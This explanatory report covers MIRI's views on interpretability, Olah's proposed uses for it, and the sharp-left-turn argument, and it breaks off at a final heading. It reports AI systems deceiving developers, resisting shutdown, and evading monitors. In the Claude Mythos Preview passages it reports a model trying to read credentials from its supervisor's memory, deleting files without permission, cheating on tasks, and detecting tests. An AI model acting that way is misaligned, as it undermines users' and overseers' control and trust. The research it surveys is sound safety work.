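# MIRI's two views of interpretability: a hope for alignment and a danger for capabilities

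## What is MIRI, and what is interpretability?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people will escape human control and cause human extinction. For most of its history it did technical research on how to prevent this, but it now works mainly on policy and public communication. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. Two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have long supported interpretability research and want much more of it. Soares has also warned that, if it succeeds, people will probably learn from it how to build more powerful AI before they learn how to make AI safe.

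### Why a trained neural network is opaque

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation, made up of simple units that researchers call neurons and arrange in layers. In a basic network each neuron takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive:

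output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The multipliers w are the neuron's weights. The weights and constants b of all the neurons are the network's parameters, and the neurons' outputs on a particular input are the network's activations. A picture or a sentence enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and the last layer outputs the answer as numbers, such as the probability that the picture shows a dog. Language models have other components besides these neurons, but those also do simple arithmetic.

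Developers choose the layout of the network, the data, and a measure L of how wrong an answer is. They do not choose the parameters, which usually start out random. A training program runs the network on an example, works out for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves it a little in that direction:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and the fraction is the rate at which the error changes as w increases. This procedure is called gradient descent. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that training repeats such nudges trillions of times.

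Training a neural network produces a list of billions of numbers that nobody wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms the network has learned. Training rewards a network for good answers, and a network can produce good answers in ways that a person could not follow.

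A developer can print out every parameter and activation in an AI model, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, but nobody knows what most of these numbers mean. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained many numbers, but its engineers could have explained each one because they had put it there for a reason.

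### What interpretability researchers do

Some interpretability researchers build models simple enough to read, such as small decision trees. Others try to find out which parts of an input led a model to a particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant to this report, try to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned.

Much of interpretability's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They use "feature" to mean a quantity that the network computes from its input, and they look for features in the activations of single neurons or of weighted combinations of neurons in one layer. They think most features correspond to something a person can recognise. A simple example is the curve detector, a neuron that activates when its part of the picture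 contains a curved edge at a certain angle. Other neurons in the same layer detect curves at other angles.

Olah and colleagues checked this reading in several ways. They had a computer adjust an image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible, and the image filled with curves. They also rotated photographs that activated one detector, and as the photographs turned, that detector gradually stopped responding while the detector for the next angle became active.

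A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and its incoming weights show how. It responds to wheels in the lower part of its patch of the image and windows in the upper part. A researcher can test this claim by changing one of the weights, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect. *Curve Circuits* (2021) went further with the curve detectors. It worked out their algorithm from the weights and used it to build an artificial network by hand. The artificial neurons responded to curves of many sizes and angles in much the same way as the originals.

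Most of a network is less tidy than this. One layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they believe it allows a network to hold more features than it has neurons. The drawback is that a single neuron may have several unrelated meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a researcher has to disentangle 25 possible connections from the single link between them.

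Researchers have since turned to language models and built tools for handling such mixtures. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Probes are much older and take less computation. To build one, a researcher picks a concept, such as "this request is harmful", collects activations from examples with and without it, and fits a statistical formula that tells the two groups apart. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but it does not by itself show what the network does with it.

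By 2025 some of these tools were useful on real tasks. Nanda singles out an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which teams of researchers searched a language model for a hidden goal that others had trained into it. Most teams found the goal, and the winning team had a sparse autoencoder. However, Nanda no longer expects anyone to understand a model completely. Yudkowsky and Soares guess in their online supplement that the field has made between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the progress it needs to deal with AI's most serious problems.

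### Capabilities and alignment

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do. Capabilities research aims to make systems do more, or do the same with fewer resources. A system is aligned when it pursues the aims its developers intend, and "alignment" refers both to this property and to the research on achieving it. As MIRI uses the word, alignment has to hold even when the system can think of strategies its developers never considered. MIRI worries most about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at every important mental task. Making a system more capable does not also make it aligned, since a system that is better at planning is also better at planning for an aim nobody wanted it to have.

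Interpretability research can serve both safety and capabilities. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) lists the drawbacks of models that people do not understand: they are "harder to use, harder to improve, and riskier to rely on". Only the last of these is plainly about safety. Sharkey and colleagues name both closer control of a network's behaviour and better network design as goals of mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability also has commercial uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 about assessments in which the law requires an explanation for each decision, which a company cannot easily give if its model is opaque.

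Suppose a researcher finds the circuit that makes a language model agree with whatever the user has just said. When she suppresses it, the model behaves more as its developers intended. It also gives more correct answers, which makes it more useful and easier to sell. If she publishes her method, a competitor with no interest in safety can use it to look for other faults that hold back its own model. The same finding has then helped both alignment and capabilities, though the example doesn't show which gains more or which gains first.

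### MIRI up to 2020

Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem, now usually called alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it focused on building communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to human survival.

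MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013 and moved into mathematical research, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Soares, a former software engineer at Google, announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* (2015) that he had just become executive director; he is now president. MIRI's *Our Team* page says he was the main author of most of the mathematical agenda, which MIRI called Agent Foundations. It dealt with questions such as how a reasoner can think about a larger world that contains it. Another strand, logical induction, concerned how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

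This was theory about minds in general rather than the study of particular trained networks. In MIRI's 2018 research update, Soares described its purpose as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He thought people could reach advanced AI by trial and error while still confused about what they were building, much as evolution produced human brains without understanding them.

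In 2017 MIRI began a second, engineering-heavy programme that was directly concerned with opacity. The 2018 update describes a search for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", as an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI's researchers also wanted to find parts of cognition that would be transparent as cognition. They thought that even a much more robust version of contemporary AI would remain too opaque to align in practice. Interpretability researchers try to understand networks that gradient descent has already produced, whereas MIRI hoped to find a different way of producing capable systems, one whose results people could understand from the beginning.

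The plan was very ambitious, and MIRI acknowledged that it was not close to practical use. The researchers were not trying to match ordinary machine learning in speed or cost, and Soares said their algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. MIRI did not publish the technical details because its policy was to keep results private by default. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had largely failed and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Without the details, outsiders can't easily judge whether the idea was bad or MIRI did not get far enough with it.

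### The people and the main texts

MIRI's *Team* page lists Yudkowsky as co-founder, Soares as president, and Malo Bourgon as chief executive. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications, has helped Soares write and edit his posts.

Chris Olah, who is not a member of MIRI, is the interpretability researcher these writers discuss most. He was at OpenAI when he and his colleagues published *Zoom In*, and he later led interpretability research at Anthropic, where Nanda worked for him.

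Evan Hubinger wrote two posts that brought Olah's ideas to readers interested in AI safety. He wrote the first, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, at about the time he moved from OpenAI to MIRI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's.) It reports that Olah ranked auditing first among the benefits of interpretability. Developers could inspect what a model had learned before releasing it, and discard it if it had learned the wrong thing. Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI when he recommended Olah's work again in his post on *Zoom In*. He left MIRI for Anthropic after three years, and was leading Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team when he appeared on episode *39* (2024) of the interview podcast AXRP. His posts are therefore evidence of what one MIRI researcher thought around 2020, and he cannot speak for MIRI now.

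The same caution applies to most of what Yudkowsky and Soares have written about interpretability, since they usually give their own opinions and not a position of the institute. The main texts are these:

- September 2021: MIRI's transcript of an online chat in which Yudkowsky answers questions from mostly anonymous participants and gives his opinion of Olah and of the alignment field.
- July 2022: Soares, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a post written with Bensinger's help, which discusses interpretability along with other researchers' proposals.
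- April 2023: Soares, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a short post on the tradeoff between the field's benefits and its risks.
- October 2023: Soares, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a longer post with his fullest argument that alignment and capabilities depend on the same understanding.
- January 2024: a statement of strategy by Bourgon, on behalf of MIRI, that puts policy and communications ahead of research.
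- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the *If Anyone Builds It* online supplement.

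## What did MIRI's researchers praise in interpretability?

Yudkowsky and Soares praised interpretability because its researchers try to find out what is happening inside a trained network, and they believe that alignment depends on knowing this. They did not expect the work to succeed in time. Their praise was also partly relative, since they had a very low opinion of most other alignment research.

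### Olah's four uses for interpretability

The fullest list of ways interpretability might help with safety is Olah's, which Hubinger set out in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, posted on 1 November 2019. Hubinger described four uses, in Olah's order of importance.

The first use of interpretability that MIRI's researchers praised was auditing a model before its release. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with a game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to work out what had changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Anthropic's later search for a hidden goal in a language model worked in much the same way. Hubinger said auditing helps as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

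Olah also hoped interpretability would lead to what he called deliberate design. Machine learning researchers mostly try many techniques and keep whatever scores best on a benchmark. If they could see why a model works, they could design the next one on purpose, with a better idea of how it might fail. Olah also expected attitudes to change. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood does not notice that nobody has calculated the load. Similarly, ignorance about models might start to look alarming only once some developers partly understand theirs.

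A further use was to give a model feedback on how it reaches its output. Ordinary training scores only the output itself, but with good enough tools a developer could also reward or penalise the process. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that this may teach the model to look right when examined with the tool while it does something else.

The last use Olah suggested was "microscope AI", which means training a model only to predict data, then using interpretability to read out what it has learned, and leaving the actions to people. Most plans for advanced AI instead involve agents, which are systems that take actions in the world. Olah's example was Google Translate, which gives an ordinary user a translation, whereas a microscope would give access to everything the system had learned about languages. Olah conceded that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he put most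 of his hope in the other uses.

All four depend on whether anyone can understand a large network thoroughly, and Olah was unusual in thinking this was possible. He compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, but people could follow it. He agreed that this work would probably speed up capabilities too, but he was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh that harm.

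In a comment on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of what he thought. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, later reviewed the post. He accepted auditing, deliberate design and feedback on process as good reasons to do the research, but he found the case for microscopes less convincing. Go players had had free access to superhuman Go programs for a couple of years and had learned a good deal from watching the programs' moves, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. He was not sure whether this was because it couldn't be done or because few had tried.

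### Yudkowsky's verdict on Olah

Yudkowsky gave his opinion of Olah in September 2021, in an online chat that MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When an anonymous participant asked how he felt about the AI safety community and its recent growth, he answered, "Very grim". He thought nearly everyone was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless once AI became superintelligent. He believed researchers chose projects they knew would succeed and produce a paper, which ruled out real research from the start.

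Yudkowsky then discussed the people he thought better of. He said Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for proposals to use AI to help supervise other AI, was trying to have foundational ideas. Yudkowsky thought the ideas were all wrong, but said that with ten more people like Christiano something might go right. He predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". When a dangerous AI arrived, he expected interpretability researchers to have an interesting picture of some pattern in layer 47, when people needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them. Even so, he thought Olah was working on a path to something important, which made him "exceptional in the field".

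After Olah, Yudkowsky mentioned some useful work by Stuart Armstrong on AI systems that accept being shut down, and a few ideas from people who had worked for MIRI. He saw the rest as a "vast desert" of work that seemed to him mostly fake, pointless or predictable, so work did not have to be very good to stand out. He thought Olah had chosen a question worth answering, but expected him to fail.

His argument with Steve Omohundro, a much more optimistic participant, helps explain why he cared about the question. Omohundro proposed running AI systems only after proving mathematically that they would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky replied that the important parts of a modern AI are huge lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. A proof might show that the computer multiplies those numbers accurately, but not whether the AI was trying to harm anyone. Somebody would first have to connect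 the numbers with what the system wants and believes. Interpretability researchers are trying to do this, although Yudkowsky thought proofs would face serious difficulties even with more readable systems.

Another participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, so Yudkowsky was undervaluing modest papers. Yudkowsky answered that he valued decades of small steps as much as anyone, but he expected less time and a harder problem. His verdict of "too late" on Olah's work depends on his forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive, so someone who expects it later could share his view of the research and be far more hopeful.

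### Soares's survey of alignment plans

In July 2022, Soares reviewed the field's plans one by one, looking for work on what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new domains while its alignment does not. He wrote most of the survey as imaginary conversations with the researchers and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them. He also commended everyone he discussed for trying.

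Soares's response to a proposal to train truthful AI is typical. If an AI were reliably truthful, people could ask it whether it was planning to deceive them. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. In his view, the proposal therefore assumed a solution to the problem he wanted solved. One of the people behind it answered in the comments that they had never meant it to solve that problem, but hoped truthful AI would put society in a better position to deal with alignment later.

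Soares's tone changed when he came to interpretability, in an imaginary exchange with Nanda. He said that more of it would be great, and he "full-throatedly" endorsed humanity putting more effort into developing the tools. He named three demanding conditions under which interpretability could solve the hard problems on its own, but doubted that the field would meet any of them. He expected it to serve instead as a "force-multiplier", useful only once there was some other plan. In his closing overview he complained that most newcomers did research that missed the point, and that some did capabilities work with a thin veneer of alignment, but he named interpretability as an exception. In the same sentence he worried that people would use it to boost capabilities long before it was good enough for the hard problems, a worry he developed in his April 2023 post.

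In the footnotes, Soares counted about three approaches supported by MIRI that attacked part of the central problem, though he thought the parts too small and the progress too slow to help much. He found one more outside MIRI, John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions". Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people who understood this structure could recognise the concepts of an alien mind. Soares was willing to add interpretability to this group if its researchers became ambitious enough. He ranked existing interpretability work lower, among research that might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the main problem. He thought at least nine other approaches either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it.

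Soares thought the existing interpretability tools were worth building as an aid. He also thought that trying to understand and redirect one of the first AGIs deserved a serious effort. He considered success very unlikely, but a bit more plausible than success for natural abstractions.

Soares admitted it was no coincidence that he thought well of some MIRI-supported researchers, because MIRI funded, or offered to fund, almost everyone whose work he thought could help with the central problem. This is a reason to discount his praise of MIRI's own approaches, but less so his praise of interpretability, since leading figures such as Olah and Nanda worked elsewhere.

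Bensinger went further in a reply to Armstrong that Soares included in the post. Armstrong wanted to start with present-day systems, such as image classifiers, and make it normal for them to become cautious and ask for guidance in unfamiliar cases. Developers would then improve the method until it worked for AGI. Bensinger thought that a cautious image classifier had little in common with a safe AGI, and compared the two to a bridge and an elevator. He agreed that developers would eventually have to solve Armstrong's problem of how an AI should extend its values to new situations, but he thought the field's "big bottleneck" was understandability, or interpretability.

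Soares said he liked the reply. Armstrong's colleague Rebecca Gorman responded that their work also aimed at interpretability and did better than existing approaches. Bensinger wrote the quoted reply on Twitter. He gave no argument in it for the word "bottleneck" and said he was giving his own inside view. The reply is good evidence of what he thought the field lacked, but it does not show that filling the gap would be enough.

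### Why they wanted to spend a billion dollars on it

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that about ten years earlier they told a major philanthropic foundation that if it could find a way to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, it absolutely should. The foundation did not, and they say they would give the same advice today. This is their own recollection, but it fits MIRI (2021), which said four years before the book that MIRI had argued for years that research like Olah's "deserves all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it".

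Yudkowsky's remark in the 2021 chat that more money for alignment would just produce more bad work applies less to interpretability, because he and Soares thought a grantmaker could judge interpretability research much more easily than research like MIRI's own. They also thought established scientists with ordinary credentials could move into the field and do good work if someone paid them enough. A foundation would not have to solve what they call the problem of "giving money to weirdos", which they think bureaucracies are very bad at.

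MIRI's theoretical work was much harder to expand than interpretability. Soares wrote in 2022 that only three to six people were attempting it. At the pace of the previous decade, he expected it to take a century to understand minds well enough to align them. Interpretability was slow too, but a new team could pick a model, explain some part of it, and pass the method on to others.

The supplement describes one such step. In late 2024, people were sharing a question that language models got wrong. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, the models chose 9.11. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model about the two numbers, some of the most active positions were associated with dates,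 the attacks of 11 September, and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model then gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded as soon as the demonstration ended. He had never seen anyone find a faulty influence inside a language model's thinking and remove it. But he knew that a programmer could easily have fixed the same fault in a five-line program. Knowing roughly what millions of positions relate to is much less than knowing everything that one of them means. He and Soares compare such successes to climbing one foot of a thousand-foot mountain, and say that each new generation of models makes the mountain higher.

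MIRI's researchers guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about a thousandth as many people as capabilities research, and a ten-thousandth of the money. If that is roughly right, the field was still very far from the scale they had recommended. More funding could plausibly produce more results like the Transluce one, but that result doesn't show how many it would take to answer the question about plotting.

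### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI also tried a less direct way of making AI understandable. On 29 November 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which would teach a language model to write out its thoughts while it worked. MIRI distinguished this from Olah's approach of studying the inside of the network, since the project would instead try to get the model to do part of its thinking in readable English.

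The plan needed a new kind of training data. MIRI chose text adventures, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Language models could already play the dungeon master fairly well. MIRI wanted human authors to write complete adventures that included the dungeon master's private thoughts at every step. In the sample it published, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. The author writes in the notes that the student's roommate Lior knows who is shouting, and in the next passage Lior names the person. Authors had to write the notes before the text and use them to produce it, because an explanation added afterwards would not show how they had decided what to write.

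Each adventure, or "run", would have about 1,000 steps, with an average of 250 words of thoughts per step. A whole run would be roughly 300,000 words, or two months' work for a skilled author. MIRI guessed that it needed about 100 runs. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten, and a further $1 million to anyone who showed they could produce 100 more.

It would then retrain a model such as GPT-3 to predict the next thoughts from the story so far, and to predict the next passage from both the story and the thoughts. If this worked, an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict where the story was heading. Someone who disliked the direction could edit the thoughts to change the story.

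Soares wrote in the announcement that he had little hope in alignment plans that rely on an AI having readable thoughts. But many researchers were counting on such plans, and he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether the plans could work in practice. MIRI also hoped the prizes would attract people who could run a project without constant supervision, because it was short of them. MIRI had first tried the project privately, in mid-2021, because it thought the method might also make models somewhat more capable. It went public when that work proved too slow.

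By January 2022 MIRI had received only one partial run of acceptable quality, 266 steps long. In March 2023 it replaced the $20,000 prizes with a flat rate of $10 a step, and that October, according to MIRI, it stopped taking on new writers. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. MIRI had found neither the data set nor a person who could build an organisation to produce it. Machine learning had also advanced, and data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two years later. The project's failure is therefore stronger evidence that MIRI had difficulty running projects than that its idea was unsound.

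Models that write out their reasoning have since become common without MIRI's data set. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, a design in which a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text the model writes, so people can read at least some of it. Shorter calculations can still happen entirely inside the network, without appearing in the text.

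## Would successful interpretability be enough to make AI safe?

Soares and Yudkowsky do not think successful interpretability would be enough to make AI safe. They expect tools built for weaker AI to fail on the systems that matter most. Even if a tool kept working, they think it would mainly show people problems they did not know how to fix. Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, agrees with a surprising amount of this, but he thinks imperfect tools are still very useful. Other critics expect AI to improve gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes along the way.

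### The sharp left turn

In June 2022, Soares described the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects some team to eventually train an AI whose abilities carry over to subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the world.

Human evolution is his main evidence that its alignment would not keep up. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which usually led to survival and children, but they could not have understood the connection. Modern people can understand it, but they still eat for pleasure and use contraception. They have used their intelligence to reach the Moon, far from the conditions in which it evolved, but they still do not aim to have as many descendants as possible.

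Soares thinks abilities spread more easily than goals because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think. An AI that misjudges how much weight a bridge can carry will fail whether its goal is to build bridges or to destroy them. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, also from June 2022. He writes that reality "hits back" at a false belief, but not at a goal that happens to produce good behaviour on every example in training. Almost any goal also gives a capable planner a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve much once it is off.

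Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI keeps the good reasoning habits it learned, such as not persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely. But it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful. Soares does not assume that the AI has rewritten its own program, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

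Evolution is only one case, which is not much evidence for a general law, and it differs from AI training in important ways. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress, and introduce clever test cases. Soares grants that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can see the difficulty coming. He also said he was summarising his view and not arguing for it in full.

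His view is hard to test. He thinks that an AI giving good answers to moral questions before a sharp left turn is not much evidence either way. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he did not say which levels. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI and how much the AI will do on its own.

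### Soares's three conditions

The three conditions that Soares set in July 2022, and doubted that interpretability would meet, were these:

- The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts inside an AGI that has been through the sharp left turn.
- The AGI's architecture turns out to be especially easy to aim at a concept that people choose.
- The tools give people such a deep understanding of this alien mind that they can do the aiming.

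To explain why interpretability tools might stop working, Yudkowsky imagined someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. This person decodes the visual cortex and gets a decent idea of what the animals are seeing. The tools keep working up through the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract ideas, and the same tools hardly help in following its thoughts about topology. Yudkowsky expects the gap to be even wider with AI. He thinks the contents of GPT-3 were probably so alien that they would not translate well into human thinking, even if people could see past the numbers.

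An obvious response is to have another AI interpret the first and improve at the same pace. Soares discussed a version of this plan and argued that an AI able to decode such a mind would itself need to be very capable, quite plausibly more capable than any system people could build that had not taken the sharp left turn. People would then have to explain why they trusted the interpreting AI.

Interpretability's record so far is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes early success with an artificially simple 512-neuron model, in which researchers found a combination of neurons that represented God. By 2024 and 2025, results were much less clear. But in April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a long safety report) on Claude Mythos Preview, a far larger model in which its researchers had found many features they could use. Better models have therefore not made the tools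 useless, but nobody has tried them on a system that meets Soares's description of the turn.

Whether understanding an AI would let engineers change its goal depends partly on its architecture. Suppose an AI stored its goal in one place, as a chess program stores the rule that checkmate wins. An engineer who found that place could write in a different goal. But if the AI's behaviour came from thousands of habits acquired in training, even an engineer who understood it well might find no single thing to replace. Yudkowsky complains in *AGI Ruin* that current training gives developers no general method for putting a chosen property inside a system, or for checking that it is there. Interpretability might eventually help with the checking, but developers could understand a network and still find it hard to give it the goal they want.

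The depth of understanding matters because people might have little time to rebuild one of the first artificial minds after getting one. Soares thought researchers had set themselves much easier targets, and that their progress was consistent with never reaching the depth needed. According to If Anyone Builds It, researchers mostly study activations, which bear on what an AI is thinking, and less often the parameters, which bear on why it is thinking it. The supplement gives the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics describes it completely, but a mechanic needs to know about the gears. Someone who wants to change an AI's goals likewise needs to understand the AI at a level where goals appear.

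### Finding a dangerous thought and removing it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that even if interpretability tools revealed that an AI was planning to kill people, nobody would learn from this how to build a stronger AI without such a plan. He adds that if one company refused to run the system, another could destroy the world two years later with its own. This second point makes a political assumption, that the discovery would not persuade everyone to stop. If it did persuade them, the discovery would be far more valuable than he allows.

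Like Olah and his co-authors, he warned against training the AI until the tool stops finding bad thoughts, because such training partly favours bad thoughts that the tool misses. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the risk of extinction, repeats this warning and adds that there are no dedicated "badness" circuits for developers to monitor or change, because the machinery that makes a superintelligence work also makes it dangerous. A system that can finish a long project has to notice obstacles and find ways round them, which people would call hustle or power-seeking depending on the setting.

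In "An Alchemy, Not a Science," chapter 11 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss AI companies' plans for aligning superintelligence. They accept that AI could help with interpretability research but write, in a passage Kraus quotes, that "being able to see problems is not the same as being able to fix ..."

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to the idea of having AI solve alignment. With luck, developers might catch an AI thinking about which parts of its plan they were least likely to understand. They could reject that plan and keep asking for new ones until they found nothing wrong, but the last plan might just be too complicated for them to see its flaws. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would act on a clear warning, since in their view companies are already ignoring some.

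Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview partly tests these claims. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and looked for features that matched a list of concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It regularly sampled records of the model at work during training and flagged those in which one of these features was unusually active, which it had never done on such a scale. It sometimes fixed training problems found this way but never used the features directly as a training signal, so it avoided the trap Yudkowsky had described.

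The researchers also studied cases from the company's own use of early versions. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed code change. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it, so it searched the computer for them and eventually tried to read them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the memory.

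The researchers then changed the strength of that feature. When they suppressed it, the model did the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also stopped searching, but this time because it often refused the task as unsafe. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely and a larger one led to refusal. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so a small increase introduces the idea of the action and a large one triggers the objection to it.

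This goes against half of MIRI's claim. Anthropic did find a feature to monitor, and it often showed that the model had registered an action as unsafe or against the rules. However, the feature did not simply cause bad behaviour, and deleting it might also have removed the model's reason to refuse. Other results were just as hard to predict. When the researchers strengthened representations of feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model less often paused to think and did more damage, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening representations of frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

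Anthropic also had trouble explaining how training had changed the model. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had become more common, but its researchers found it difficult to trace this to particular features. In some cases they got further by searching the training data for phrases and commands that resembled the bad behaviour. They still believe that overly aggressive actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version, which suggests that developers can reduce a fault without fully understanding it. This is less reassuring if, as MIRI argues, training mostly changes surface behaviour.

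It also doesn't show whether the tools would work against an AI with secret aims of its own. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was fairly confident the model was trying to complete users' tasks, though in ways the users would not have wanted.

### Why the theory has to work at the first real attempt

In October 2023 Soares gave another reason for doubt that would apply even if interpretability led to a good theory of how AI minds work. People would test the theory on AIs that could not take over the world, but would eventually have to rely on it for an AI that could.

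His example is Bob, whom a country is considering making its dictator. The country first makes him mock dictator of a town and watches how he behaves. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job. As real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. That is a different choice, so his good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of what he would do with the army.

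Researchers could try to get round this by feeding an AI false information suggesting that it had real power, and then using interpretability to read its thoughts. Soares thought this would help, but someone still has to judge whether the AI's state in the laboratory matches its state when the opportunity is real. That judgement comes from the theory the researchers are trying to test.

He compared the problem to Newton's mechanics, which made extraordinarily good predictions for every experiment people could do at the time. In Newton's theory an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. The correct formula, from Einstein's theory of relativity, is

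p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For a satellite moving at 8 kilometres a second, Newton's answer is wrong by less than one part in a billion. At nine tenths of the speed of light it is too small by a factor of about 2.3. The early signs that something was wrong were slight, such as a small anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. A probe launched towards a distant planet at such a speed, on Newton's theory alone, would be lost.

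The analogy offers some hope, because Newton's theory is good enough to put satellites into orbit. Soares concluded that people should ask as little as possible of the first powerful AI. He also called this worry something of a luxury, since nobody was close to a theory that explained even the laboratory results.

Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* that weak systems would not display all the problems in advance. One problem that comes with greater intelligence is an AI behaving well to deceive its developers. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, roughly half the others will first appear after the AI has started hiding things. The fraction is only illustrative, but the argument applies to any problem that appears after deception. He also thought an AI might face the real choice of whether to overpower its makers only when it expected to win.

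A mild form of Bob's problem has already appeared. Anthropic ran many simulated conversations to see how Mythos Preview would behave, and excluded those that told the model it was in a test. In 7.6% of the remaining turns, the model showed signs of believing it was being tested, and in most of these it wrote nothing about it. The researchers found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary work inside the company.

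They then suppressed the features that represent being in a test and reran a range of tests on an earlier version of the model. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This is close to what Soares had proposed, and it revealed something that the model's written answers did not. The tools are still uncertain. One is a model trained to describe activations in English, and Anthropic warns that it may make up details.

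### Nanda's case for several layers of defence

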